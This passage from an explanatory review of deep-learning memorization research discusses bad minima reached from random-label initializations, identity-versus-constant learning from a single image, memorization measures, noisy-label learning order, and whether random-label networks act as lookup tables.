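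The extra examples can also have correct labels, and then the sharper solutions generalize better. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained one network on a small part of MNIST and others on more of it, then examined them all on the small part only, which every network fit. The network trained on just the small part had by far the largest surrounding region of weights where the loss stays below 0.1, but the worst test accuracy. When they added wrongly labeled examples instead, even about 3% extra made this region noticeably smaller in most runs. Additional data of either kind thus tends to make the solution sharper, whether it raises or lowers test accuracy.

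All the runs with mislabeled examples minimized a loss that included the wrong labels. They prove that a network can fit the correctly labeled training examples perfectly and still generalize poorly, but they don't show whether SGD would ever stop at such a network if it trained only on correctly labeled data.

### Starting from weights that fit random labels

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) demonstrated the claim in their title, *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, by training a network in two stages. They first made several copies of each training image, set a random share of the pixels in each copy to zero, and gave every copy a random label. They trained the network on these copies until it fit them, or as nearly as it could. Then they trained the same network, starting from the resulting weights, on the original images with the true labels. They call these starting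 weights an adversarial initialization, although making them requires no knowledge of the true labels.

The researchers compared plain SGD with SGD plus every combination of data augmentation, weight decay and momentum. These are the test accuracies in percent for ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Average training accuracy was above 99.99% in every case.

| Second-stage training | Random start | Start from random labels |
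|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8 | 56.0 |
| Augmentation | 93.4 | 89.4 |
| Weight decay | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| Momentum | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 94.7 | 94.2 |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Weight decay and momentum | 89.1 | 88.9 |
| All three | 95.3 | 95.3 |

With plain SGD, the two networks had the same architecture, training images, labels and training accuracy, but one made nearly three times as many mistakes on test images as the other. The researchers found the same pattern with four architectures on four datasets. The drop in test accuracy reached 40% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and was smaller for the DenseNet architecture.

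In a linear model, the starting weights can affect the final weights even when the fit is perfect. In the earlier example, with the single training input x = (1, 2) and label 5, SGD ends at w = (1, 2) if it starts from zero. If it starts at (4, −2), the initial prediction is also 4 − 4 = 0, so SGD takes the same steps and ends at (5, 0), which fits the example perfectly too. The starting vector (4, −2) is at a right angle to the training input, so it has no effect on the training loss and SGD never removes it from the weights.

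Weight decay shrinks all the weights a little at every step. In directions that the training data don't constrain, the loss doesn't push the weights back up, so that part of them fades away. Augmentation helps by adding new inputs, which leaves fewer unconstrained directions.

Deep networks are not linear, but the distances that Liu and colleagues measured fit this picture. They divided the distance between the starting and final weights by the norm of the final weights. When plain SGD fit ResNet-18 to the true CIFAR-10 labels, this ratio was 0.95 from a random start and only 0.21 from the adversarial one, where SGD changed the network just enough to get the training labels right. With all three additions the ratio was 12.4, partly because the weights shrank. A ratio that large means the starting weights had at least 11.4 times the norm of the final ones.

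The table only partly supports Liu and colleagues' conclusion that explicit regularization matters far more than researchers had thought. Momentum alone closed almost the whole gap, more than either augmentation or weight decay did, yet it isn't usually counted as a regularizer. It wouldn't help in the linear model, where it only repeats earlier steps. It may have helped here by making the steps larger. When each step keeps 90% of the previous one, a series of steps in the same direction can grow to ten times the nominal size. The researchers warn that plain SGD might also escape with an unusually large learning rate, so they kept to standard schedules.

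Label noise can also move a network away from a solution that generalizes poorly. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) started from an adversarial initialization that already fit the true labels but had 48% test accuracy. Ordinary SGD would stay there, because at zero loss every batch has a gradient of zero. Adding fresh random noise to the labels at every step kept the weights moving, and test accuracy rose to within 1% of the normal level.

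Recent work describes networks as retaining their initial weights to varying degrees. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) reports that the same architecture can preserve or erase the scale of its initial weights, depending on the number of updates, batch size, learning rate and regularization. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) found that networks with different initial weights can memorize the same random labels and still disagree on new images.

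Repeated random relabeling is also now a standard test in research on loss of plasticity, the declining ability of some networks to learn new tasks. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) uses it to measure whether a network can still fit its training data. That test would not have detected the damage in Liu and colleagues' experiments, where networks with an adversarial start fit the true labels about as fast as the others.

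### One image, two functions

The effect of architecture is easiest to see when the training set is as small as possible. In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) trained networks to reproduce a single MNIST image of a "7" when given that image as input. Two simple functions do this perfectly. The identity function returns any input unchanged, and the constant function always returns the "7". The researchers then tested the networks on other digits, pictures of clothing and geometric patterns to see which function each had learned.

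A fully connected network with one layer and no nonlinearity learned neither. It computes Wx, where W is a table of 784 × 784 = 614,656 weights, and the training image supplies only 784 equations. As in the linear model above, gradient descent changes W only in its response to the training image x̂. The researchers proved that the trained network's output on a new image x is

f(x) = x∥ + W⁰x⊥,

where x∥ is the part of x parallel to x̂, x⊥ is the rest, and W⁰ is the table of random initial weights. The network reproduces whatever the new image has in common with the "7" and turns the rest into noise.

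Deeper fully connected networks tended toward the constant function, even without nonlinearities. A deep network without nonlinearities can't be exactly constant, because it maps a blank input of zeros to zeros, but its outputs look like the "7". Its layers together can compute only what a single layer can, and the training example was also the same. Adding layers therefore changed the learned function only by changing the path that gradient descent took through the weights.

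Convolutional networks behaved differently. With one layer, a 5 by 5 filter has 25 weights, and it must produce the right value at each of the image's 784 pixels. If the patches around those pixels vary enough, only the identity filter fits them all. A perfect fit then proves that the network has learned the rule, as with the restricted formulas for addition modulo 5.

Networks with more layers had several possible solutions, and the number of layers determined which one they learned. Networks of up to about five layers still learned a good approximation of the identity function, apart from flaws near the edges. Those of intermediate depth acted like edge detectors, and those with 20 layers returned the "7" for every input. Producing the same digit every time is difficult for a convolutional network because it applies the same filters everywhere and so has no direct information about position.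 The 20-layer network appears to have used the padding around the image to determine position, building up the digit from the borders inward over its last several layers.

The number of weights did not determine whether a network learned the identity or the constant. A five-layer network with 1,024 channels per layer and 78.7 million weights came close to the identity, while a 20-layer network with 128 channels per layer and 7.4 million weights learned the constant. Filter size mattered more. Even a five-layer network leaned strongly toward the constant when its filters were 57 by 57, large enough to cover the whole image from any position. Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, pushed fully connected networks toward the identity. The optimizer and how the initial weights were drawn also changed the results on new images.

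*On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (2025) describes a theory that may explain part of this. According to this theory, deep fully connected networks favor functions with a low bottleneck rank, which is roughly the smallest number of dimensions that can carry all the information the function needs. The identity function has a very high rank, while a constant function needs no information about the input. But the theory assumes weight decay, which the experiment with the "7" did not use.

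Zhang and colleagues call learning the constant function "memorization" and learning the identity function "generalization." Both functions fit the training image perfectly, so the constant function is a mistake only because the experimenters intended the network to learn the identity.

The result also doesn't carry over directly to large datasets, where no constant output fits the training data. The 20-layer convolutional network did learn the identity when trained on all 60,000 MNIST images. Fully connected networks reproduced digits well, including new ones, but failed on other patterns. Testing only on digits would have shown little difference between the architectures.

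### How contrived the bad solutions are

Wu and colleagues tried four ordinary ways of drawing random initial weights for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. All gave 100% training accuracy, and test accuracy ranged from 79.1% to 84.6%. This spread of 5.5 percentage points is much smaller than the 29 points that Liu and colleagues produced on purpose. Solutions as bad as theirs are evidently rare in normal practice, where people don't train a classifier on random labels first or reward it for mistakes.

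The objection is right that such solutions rarely occur, but the experiments were designed to test whether they can occur at all. They can, so something besides the fit, such as the starting weights, must usually prevent them. Milder forms of the experimental conditions are also common, since real datasets contain some wrong labels and engineers often start from weights trained for another task.

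Ordinary choices can make large differences too. In the random-start column of the table, test accuracy runs from 84.8% to 95.3% at 100% training accuracy, so the worst recipe makes about three times as many mistakes as the best. The recipes' training losses may differ, though, since weight decay and augmentation change what training minimizes. Huang and colleagues compared a small ResNet with a linear model that used products of pixel values, each with fewer than 300,000 weights. Both fit the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly, but the ResNet got 92% of the test images right and the linear model 49%.

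Networks can differ widely even when both training and test accuracy are similar. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) trained MNIST classifiers from several standard kinds of random initial weights, and the classifiers did about equally well on normal test images. When the researchers slightly altered the images to cause mistakes, the accuracy gap between the best and worst kinds of initialization grew to around 60%.

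## Real labels and random labels compared during training

Networks trained on real labels and on random labels can reach the same training error in different ways. In the 2016 experiment, the loss took longer to start falling when the labels were random. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) looked for more differences to find out whether networks fit real data the same way they fit noise.

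"A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks" uses an informal working definition of memorization, "the behavior exhibited by DNNs [deep neural networks] trained on noise". By this definition, a network that behaves differently on real data is doing something other than memorizing. But the definition does not specify what networks do on noise, which may include using features that several images share.

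Most of the experiments used MLPs with two hidden layers on MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The noisy data had either random labels or Gaussian noise in place of the images.

### Easy examples and influential examples

If a network stored every example separately, no example should be much easier to learn than another. To test this, Arpit and colleagues trained an MLP 100 times, each time for one pass through the data with new initial weights and a new order of examples. They counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time.

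With noise images, the counts varied only about as much as chance predicts. If the average success rate were 15%, chance would put about 95% of the examples between 8 and 22 successes out of 100. Real images with random labels also varied much less in difficulty than real images with their real labels, but more than chance predicts. The researchers take this as a sign that networks use some patterns shared across examples even when fitting random labels. For instance, an image might be easier if a few similar images happened to get the same label.

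The next test measured how strongly each training image influences the rest of training. For an image x with pixels x₁, x₂ and so on, the loss-sensitivity after t steps of SGD is

g(x, t) = Σₚ |∂Lₜ/∂xₚ|,

where Lₜ is the loss after those steps. Changing a pixel would have changed the weight updates made with that image, and therefore the later loss. The researchers computed the effect by differentiating back through all t steps, and averaged it over the course of training. This is expensive, so they used 1,000 MNIST digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels and a network with two layers of 16 units.

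The experiment used the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality best known from income statistics, to summarize how sensitivity was distributed across the examples. The coefficient is 0 if all the examples have the same sensitivity and approaches 1 if a single example has all of it. If 100 of the 1,000 examples shared all the sensitivity equally, it would be 0.9. With real data, a small part of the training set had high sensitivity, so the coefficient was high. With noise images, nearly every example had high sensitivity, so the coefficient was lower.

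Arpit and colleagues conclude that the measure is sensitive to memorization, but another of their results complicates this. When they gave every example its own class, the network had to learn 1,000 unrelated labels whether the images were real or noise, yet the two cases still differed. At least part of the difference must therefore come from the images rather than from the number of labels the network had to memorize.

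### Time to fit the data

Arpit and colleagues also counted the passes through the data that a network needed to reach 100% training accuracy. Networks with fewer hidden units needed more passes, and so did larger datasets. Both effects were stronger when some of the images were noise. They explain that a new real example is partly redundant, because it follows patterns the network can learn from the others, while a new noise example has to be memorized separately. But the more recent *Memorization in image classification* reports that the number of passes needed for complete memorization can fall as the dataset grows.

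On clean MNIST, 4,096 hidden units per layer gave nearly the best validation accuracy (accuracy on held-out examples), but larger networks did better when the training set contained noise. The researchers suggest that extra capacity lets a network fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned from the real data. This differs from the traditional advice to use a smaller network, so that it can learn only the most regular patterns. On CIFAR-10, larger networks also did better with noise images, but the researchers found no relationship between network size and accuracy with random labels.

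### Simple patterns first

Arpit and colleagues introduced the critical sample ratio to track how complicated the learned function becomes during training. An image is critical if changing each pixel by at most a fixed amount r can change the label the network predicts. The ratio is the share of critical images in a dataset. A high ratio means that many images lie close to a boundary between two predicted classes, which suggests that the network has divided the space of images finely.

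For CIFAR-10 they set r to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 255, too small a change for a person to notice. They searched for x̂ by repeatedly nudging every pixel in the direction that most changes the network's output, adding random noise so the search doesn't get stuck. The search can miss a suitable x̂, so the measured ratio is a lower bound.

On validation images, the critical sample ratio rose during training and then leveled off, for real data and for both kinds of noise. It was much higher for the networks trained on noise. In the most informative runs, 20% to 80% of the labels were random and the rest were real. Validation accuracy in these runs peaked before the network had fit its training set, then fell as the network fit the random labels, while the critical sample ratio rose sharply. The researchers conclude that networks learn simple patterns first and memorize afterwards.

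In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) measured both phases. They replaced some MNIST labels with wrong ones and trained an MLP for 200 passes in batches of 256 images, with ten runs per noise level. The figures are averages in percent.

| Wrong labels | Best test accuracy | Final test accuracy | Mislabeled images given their true class, pass 5 | Mislabeled images given their wrong label, pass 200 |
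|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 97.3 | 85.5 | 96.3 | 97.9 |
| 40 | 96.5 | 65.9 | 95.7 | 98.0 |
| 60 | 94.8 | 43.0 | 93.8 | 97.4 |
| 80 | 86.3 | 20.0 | 82.8 | 96.2 |

After five passes, the network assigned most of the mislabeled images to their true class, even though training had penalized it for doing so. It began to memorize the wrong labels after about ten to twelve passes. Test accuracy had already peaked between passes three and six.

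With 40% wrong labels, the training error fell from about 41% at pass 5 to 1.3% at the end, and the test error rose from about 4% to 34% over roughly the same period. The final training error doesn't show that the network was far better on new images earlier, when it fit its training data much worse. Someone who has both the training and test curves can see this and stop training early.

*Reason to Rote* (2025) reports the same order in language models trained on arithmetic with some wrong answers. If the training data contained 3012 + 2473 = 7143, the model first learned to give the correct answer, 5485, even though it had never seen that answer for that sum. It memorized 7143 later. These models also ended with near-perfect accuracy on new sums, so memorizing the wrong answers did not have to damage what they had learned before.

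### Dropout slows memorization

If networks fit patterns and noise in different ways, a regularizer might hinder one more than the other. Arpit and colleagues trained separate convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with real labels and random labels, using several regularizers at many strengths. They compared the final training accuracy on random labels with the best validation accuracy on real ones.

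Dropout worked best, and could greatly reduce how many random labels a network fit while keeping validation accuracy on real data about the same. It worked especially well when combined with adversarial training, which adds images altered to cause mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues had found that regularizers did not reliably prevent memorization. The two results are compatible, since Arpit and colleagues tried dropout rates as high as 0.9 and claim only that regularization slows memorization. They also argue that a training procedure's effective capacity can't explain why the procedure works differently on real and random labels, because the capacity is the same for both. They suggest looking for a notion of capacity that depends on the data.

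### Rank and alignment of the weights

The labels also leave traces in the weights. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, David Yunis's doctoral thesis, followed these traces through training, in a chapter based on a 2024 paper. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix of weights as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how much of the input lies along a direction v, multiplies that by the singular value σ, and produces an output along a direction u. If a few singular values are much larger than the rest, the layer responds mainly to a few directions in its input. The thesis measures this by the effective rank,

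−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ.

The effective rank is log 4, or about 1.39, for four equal singular values, and about 0.17 for values of 97, 1, 1 and 1.

The main comparison trained a four-layer MLP on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs with three random seeds. Yunis kept the learning rate constant because a changing rate might have affected training on the two kinds of labels differently. The network reached zero training error with both, but its inner layers had low effective rank with true labels and much higher effective rank with random ones. Yunis suggests that images of the same class share structure, which shows up in the weights, and that random labels provide no such shared structure.

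The thesis also measures alignment between neighboring layers by computing |u · v′| for the strongest directions, where u is an output direction of one layer and v′ is the corresponding input direction of the next. A value of 1 means the second layer responds most strongly to exactly what the first produces most strongly. With true labels, alignment appeared in the middle layers and lasted, while with random labels it appeared and then disappeared as training went on.

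That sequence would be consistent with a network that first learns some shared structure and then has to unlearn it, though the experiment doesn't show that this happened. A VGG and an LSTM gave similar but weaker results. The LSTM never fit all its random labels, so only the MLP and VGG results compare networks that fit their training data equally well.

### When noisy labels come first

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found the opposite order, with networks fitting wrong labels slightly earlier than correct ones. They trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, using half of all pairs and replacing some of the labels with wrong ones. Each step used the full training set instead of a small batch. The networks fit the wrong labels first with four optimizers, and the lead was larger when fewer labels were wrong.

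Liu and Lu explain this through the gradients. Let C be the gradient of the total loss on the correctly labeled examples and N the gradient on the mislabeled ones. A small step moves the weights in the direction −(C + N), so to a first approximation the loss per example falls at a rate proportional to

- C · (C + N) / (number of correct labels), for the correctly labeled examples
- N · (C + N) / (number of wrong labels), for the mislabeled ones.

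Suppose nine correctly labeled examples have the summed gradient C = (3, 0) and one mislabeled example has the gradient N = (−0.5, 1.5). The gradients partly conflict, since C · N = −1.5. A small step along their sum still reduces both losses, at a rate of 7.5/9, or about 0.83, per correctly labeled example and 1 for the mislabeled one, so it helps the mislabeled example more. Liu and Lu measured this pattern at the start of training. They expect it to weaken with small batches, because a step that helps fit the wrong labels in one batch usually doesn't help fit the wrong labels in the next.

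The same formula can also produce the usual order. If N were (−1.5, 0.5), the second rate would be −2, and the loss on the mislabeled example would rise. *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks* (2023) describes this case, in which the correct labels dominate the gradient early in training, so error falls on correctly labeled examples and rises on mislabeled ones. The gradient account therefore describes what happened on modular addition, but predicting it would require knowing more about the data.

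*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up whose authors include Liu and Lu, traces the effect to repeated labels. In modular addition, pairs with the same first number a always have different correct answers. Modulo 5, the answers for a = 2 are 2, 3, 4, 0 and 1. Making the answer 3 more likely whenever a = 2 therefore helps with one pair and hurts with the other four. Random labels do repeat among pairs with the same a, so the same change can help with several pairs at once.

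The lead should be larger when fewer labels are wrong, because a correctly labeled pair then shares its label with fewer other training pairs in its row. For addition modulo 113 with half of all pairs in the training set, a correctly labeled pair shares its label with an average of about 0.05 others in its row if 10% of the labels are wrong, and about 0.4 if 80% are wrong. For a mislabeled pair, the average is about 0.5 in both cases.

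Liu and Lu cite an MNIST experiment as evidence that the effect extends beyond arithmetic. With 5% of the labels wrong, a three-layer network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the correct ones after the first full-batch pass. After the second pass, the figures were 6.47% and 46.29%. These figures don't establish that the network had memorized anything. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, a network that gets 2.86% of images right will match about 97.14/9 = 10.8% of the wrong labels by chance. The same calculation gives 6.0% for the second pass. With 20% of the labels wrong, the reported figures are again close to those expected by chance.

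Baygorrea and Gomes define this chance level as the match a network would achieve if its predictions didn't depend on which examples had wrong labels. On modular addition, the chance level is below 1%, so it can't explain why the networks fit the wrong labels first.

The arithmetic result limits the claim that networks learn patterns first. The clearest evidence is that the networks reached 100% training accuracy quickly, but their test accuracy improved substantially only much later. At first, therefore, they were mostly memorizing the correct labels too, and the small lead of the wrong labels was a difference between two kinds of memorization. The networks did eventually learn the rule, and Liu and Lu could recover it from the weights even when 80% of the labels were wrong. Networks seem to learn patterns first when simple features predict many labels at once, as they do in photographs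 and digits. In modular addition, neither number alone helps predict the answer, so a network has no such features to learn early.

### Why these measures don't classify a single network

All these measures are for comparing groups of runs, because a critical sample ratio or an effective rank is high or low only relative to that of a similar network trained on other labels. Both depend on the architecture and the data, and the critical sample ratio also depends on the choice of r. Stronger weight decay lowers the effective rank even when the labels stay the same. Yunis's thesis adds that a high rank may be necessary for some tasks, such as language modeling, where a network may have to memorize rare words.

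One result from Baygorrea and Gomes comes closer to a test. For each training image, they multiplied the entropy of the predicted probabilities by a measure of how far those probabilities were from uniform. The product is zero when the network is completely undecided or completely certain, and larger in between. Among SGD runs that had fit their training labels, the average product correctly separated all the networks trained on partly wrong labels from those trained on correct ones. Training error could not have separated them, though their training losses may have differed. All the runs used the same architecture and dataset, and the researchers knew which labels were wrong. To apply the measure to an unfamiliar network, someone would first have to train similar networks on known labels to learn what values to expect.

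## Whether a network trained on random labels is a lookup table

A network that fits random labels has memorized them, and the simplest picture of such a network is a table with one entry per training image. Researchers can test this picture by checking whether the network behaves like a literal table. The entries of a table are separate, so adding more shouldn't change how many times the network must train on each image, and knowing some shouldn't help predict the others. A table also contains nothing about images in general, so it needs a fallback for any image that isn't in it, such as a default answer or the label of the most similar image in the table.

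### Predictions on new images

If networks trained on the same random labels had the same fallback, they would give the same answers on new images. In *Memorization in image classification*, Jeevesh Attri and Florentin Guth tested this with three groups of 20 convolutional networks. One group learned CIFAR-10 with its true labels, one learned it with random labels, and one learned to label images made of random pixels. The networks within a group differed only in their initial weights.

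Attri and Guth measured disagreement within a group by the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). For a given image, let pₘ be the probabilities that network m assigns to the ten classes, and let p̄ be the average of these over all M networks. Then

JSD = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ),

where H(p) = −Σₖ p(k) log p(k) is the entropy. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes share it equally. The formula takes the spread of the group's average prediction and subtracts the spread that is already there within each network's own prediction.

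The study measures divergence on a scale from 0 to 10. The divergence is 0 if all 20 networks are certain of "cat". It is also 0 if every network gives each class a probability of 10%, because the networks are undecided but don't disagree. It is 10 if each of the ten classes has two networks that are certain of it. If each of the 20 networks picked a class at random and was certain of it, the divergence would average about 8.9, because random picks rarely spread evenly.

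With true labels, disagreement between networks stayed low on both training and test images. With random labels, the networks' predictions on the training images diverged for a while and then converged almost perfectly, as they had to once every network fit the same labels. On test images, each network became more confident as training went on, but the networks disagreed more with each other. The contrast was even sharper with random pixels.

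This rules out a shared fallback, but each network could still have its own, such as copying the label of the nearest training image under a measure of distance that depends on its initial weights. The experiment doesn't distinguish this from other ways of producing confident, conflicting answers. The networks trained on random labels also disagreed somewhat less than independent random picks would, while those trained on random pixels came close to that level. The difference could come from something the networks share, or from some networks being more confident than others, which the comparison doesn't account for.

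Earlier work had suggested the same. In *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, Gu and Tresp (2019) conclude that networks have "One way to Learn and N ways to Memorize". They trained two copies of the classifier VGG11 from different initial weights, along with a larger VGG and a ResNet. They used an image generator to find pictures that maximized each class's output in the first network, and compared the other networks' predictions on these pictures. The predictions nearly matched when the networks were trained on true labels, but differed widely when the labels were random, even between the two copies of VGG11.

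The claim that there is "one way to learn" is too strong, because the method compares networks only on pictures that the first network classifies with great confidence, where agreement is most likely. Networks that fit the true labels perfectly can differ greatly, as Liu and colleagues showed by starting training from weights fitted to random labels.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, compared hidden activations instead of predictions, using canonical correlation analysis. This method finds weighted sums of the units in one network that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of the units in another. In later layers, networks trained on true labels were much more similar to one another than networks trained on random labels were. The networks trained on random labels were no more similar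 to each other than to a network trained on true labels. In early layers, all the networks were equally similar to one another.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) shows that the method can't measure similarity meaningfully when a layer has more units than there are images, because its result stays the same under any invertible linear change to the activations. If 100 images produce 100 linearly independent patterns of activation in each of two networks, some invertible linear map turns one set of patterns exactly into the other, however different the networks are. The comparison therefore needs many more images than units.

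### How often a network must see each image

If a network stored each random label separately, the number of times it had to see an image before memorizing its label wouldn't depend on how many other images it was learning. Attri and Guth trained networks on 3,125 to 50,000 images and counted the passes until training accuracy reached 95%. Each pass shows every image once. They summarize the counts by

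t(n) = a + b/n,

where n is the number of images. For random labels and a fixed batch size, a was 34.7 and b was roughly 75,000. With 3,125 images the formula gives 34.7 + 24, or about 59 passes, and with 50,000 images it gives 34.7 + 1.5, or about 36. The network thus needed fewer looks at each image when it had more labels to memorize, although Arpit and colleagues had found that larger datasets take more passes. The count also fell for random pixels, so the effect doesn't depend on shapes that natural images have in common.

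Attri and Guth take this as evidence that the network doesn't learn the pairs independently, but a simpler explanation, that it stores each pair separately after a slow start, would produce the same curve. The value of b was nearly the same for true labels, random labels and random pixels, between 72,000 and 78,000, which suggests that it has little to do with memorization. Each update used 108 images, so b/n passes through n images always take b/108 updates, or about 700. On this reading, every run needs a warm-up of about 700 updates, after which each image needs about 35 presentations, regardless of how many other images there are. A smaller dataset needs more passes only because each pass contributes fewer updates to the warm-up.

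The count also fell when the batch size grew with the dataset, which kept each pass at about 29 updates. But the learning rate grew too, and at full size, 29 steps at a learning rate of 0.16 can move the weights about as far as the 463 steps at 0.01 that a pass took with the fixed batch size. Each point on the curves also comes from a single run, and Attri and Guth offer the formula only as a description of their data. The result is therefore weak evidence against separate storage.

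The same experiments measured how wide a network must be to memorize n labels. For random labels with the fixed batch size, the necessary width grew roughly as n to the power 0.4. The number of weights in these networks grows roughly as the square of the width, so it had to grow roughly as n to the power 0.8, and twice as many labels needed about 74% more weights. A lookup table with a separate entry for each label would need 100% more storage. The two figures are fairly close, but the networks had at most 100 passes through the data, so the measurement reflects both how much a network can store and how fast it learns.

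### Recovering memorized pairs from other pairs

A more direct test is whether some of the memorized pairs can be used to predict the others. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, trained a teacher network to memorize random labels, then trained a student network on part of the teacher's training set and tested it on the rest. A student that learned from the plain labels could only guess on the remaining inputs, because the labels were random.

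The students learned instead from soft labels, the probabilities that the teacher assigned to all the classes. Behrens and Zdeborová divided the teacher's scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. If the scores are 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At 10, they are 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, so the student's loss depends much more on the teacher's scores for the second and third classes. At 0.1, almost all the probability is on the first class, and the soft label is practically the same as a plain one.

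In one experiment, GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, memorized 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each randomly assigned one of 1,000 classes. Student models with the same architecture then learned from this teacher's soft labels for 20%, 50% or 80% of the sequences. On the sequences they had never seen, the students gave the memorized class 21%, 52% and 65% of the time, respectively, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

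A linear teacher shows how this is possible. Suppose the teacher computes the score w·x and answers "plus" when the score is positive and "minus" when it is negative. With the weights w = (1, −2), it has memorized the label plus for the input (1, 0), minus for (0, 1) and plus for (3, 1). A student that sees only the labels of the first two inputs learns that w₁ is positive and w₂ is negative, but it can't determine the sign of 3w₁ + w₂, the score for (3, 1). A student that sees the scores of the first two inputs, 1 and −2, learns both weights, so it can compute 3 − 2 = 1 for (3, 1) and correctly answer "plus".

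The same thing happens at a larger scale. A linear model with 1,600 weights can memorize random two-class labels for about 3,100 random inputs. If the teacher has memorized 2,400 labels and the student sees the teacher's scores for 80% of those inputs, the student has 1,920 equations for 1,600 unknowns. It therefore recovers the teacher's weights exactly and can compute the other 480 labels. As expected, Behrens and Zdeborová found that students reached at least 99% accuracy on the held-back pairs once they had more equations than unknowns.

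When the networks had a hidden layer, some students memorized the soft labels they were given and did better than chance on the held-back pairs. Others, with enough data, came to match the teacher on all inputs, and their accuracy on the held-back pairs jumped to 100% partway through training. Accuracy fell when the researchers set the smallest entries of each soft label to zero, so even the teacher's smallest probabilities carried information about other pairs.

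In a lookup table, no entry depends on the others. These teachers had to fit all their labels with one set of weights, so the scores for each input also depended on the labels of other inputs. This is the clearest evidence against separate storage, at least for the synthetic data in the study. *Knowledge Distillation for Random Data*, a 2025 workshop abstract, reports a similar effect with randomized real-world data and argues against "simple key-value views of memory".

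### What the network learns about the images

Random labels contain no information about the images, but the images have structure, and a network can learn some of it while memorizing the labels. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues studied this in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) using principal components, which are the perpendicular directions along which a dataset varies independently, ordered from most variation to least.

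Maennel and colleagues proved that training on random labels gives first-layer weights whose principal components align with those of the inputs. The proof assumes that the inputs come from a zero-mean Gaussian distribution and that the initial weights favor no direction. The result describes the weights on average over many training runs.

The proof uses symmetry. Each input can be described by its coordinates along the principal components. Flipping the sign of coordinate i in every input leaves the distributions of the inputs and the initial weights unchanged. The labels have no connection to the inputs, so the flip doesn't affect them either. Training on the flipped inputs must therefore produce weights with the same statistics as before, but it also produces the original weights with coordinate i flipped, which reverses the sign of the product wᵢwⱼ for every other coordinate j. The average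 of wᵢwⱼ therefore equals its own negative, so it is zero. This means the weights have no correlation between different principal directions of the data, which is what it means for the components to line up. The argument fails with real labels because flipping the inputs changes which inputs go with which labels.

The theorem alone doesn't show that the network learned anything. Initial weights that favor no direction vary equally along every axis, so they satisfy the conclusion before training starts. The evidence of learning is how much the trained weights vary along each component of the data. In experiments, the weights varied more along components where the data varied more, but only up to a point, and they varied less along the components where the data varied most. The pattern on CIFAR-10 was similar for random and real labels.

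What the network learns about the images can also speed up later training. Maennel and colleagues trained VGG16 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then on 25,000 different images. It fit the new images faster than a network that started from scratch, whether the new labels were real or random. Training on random labels tends to increase the size of the weights, which affects how fast a network learns. To test whether this explained the speedup, the researchers scaled the weights back to their initial norm before the second stage, and the network still learned faster.

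In a small convolutional network trained on random labels, the researchers replaced the first-layer filters with new random filters that had the same variances and correlations. This preserved almost all of the speedup in later training on real labels, so the speedup depended little on the individual filters. They then constructed filters for three convolutional layers from the principal components of the images and of each layer's outputs, without using any labels. After 100 steps of training on real labels, a network with these filters had 41% training accuracy, compared with 31% for one with ordinary random weights. This matched the benefit of reusing three layers from a network trained on random labels. The benefit therefore came from information about the images, which a table of labels wouldn't contain.

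But with a different scale of initial weights and a different number of random classes, VGG16 first trained on random labels learned the second set of images more slowly than VGG16 trained from scratch. Maennel and colleagues trace this to the later layers, where many units had become so specialized that few new images activated them. The slowdown was smaller in wider networks. In both settings, the networks first trained on random labels also had lower final test accuracy on real labels than networks trained from scratch.

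### True classes in the hidden layers

A probe can test whether the hidden layers still separate the true classes after a network has memorized wrong labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) built such a probe in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. For each class, they found the subspace that captures 99% of the variation in a layer's activations on the training images labeled as that class. The probe assigns a new image to the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with the image's activations.

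Most of their results concern partly shuffled labels. In one case, they gave each MNIST image a random label with 80% probability. An MLP trained on these labels got 32% of test images right, while the probe, using the same labels, got over 80%. This was possible because about 28% of the labels were still correct and each of the nine wrong digits accounted for only 8%, so the images with a given label still showed that digit more often than any other.

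This number is weaker evidence about the effect of training than it seems, because the probe gave no better results on the trained network than on an untrained one with random weights. For most other networks and levels of shuffling, at least one layer of the trained network gave better results.

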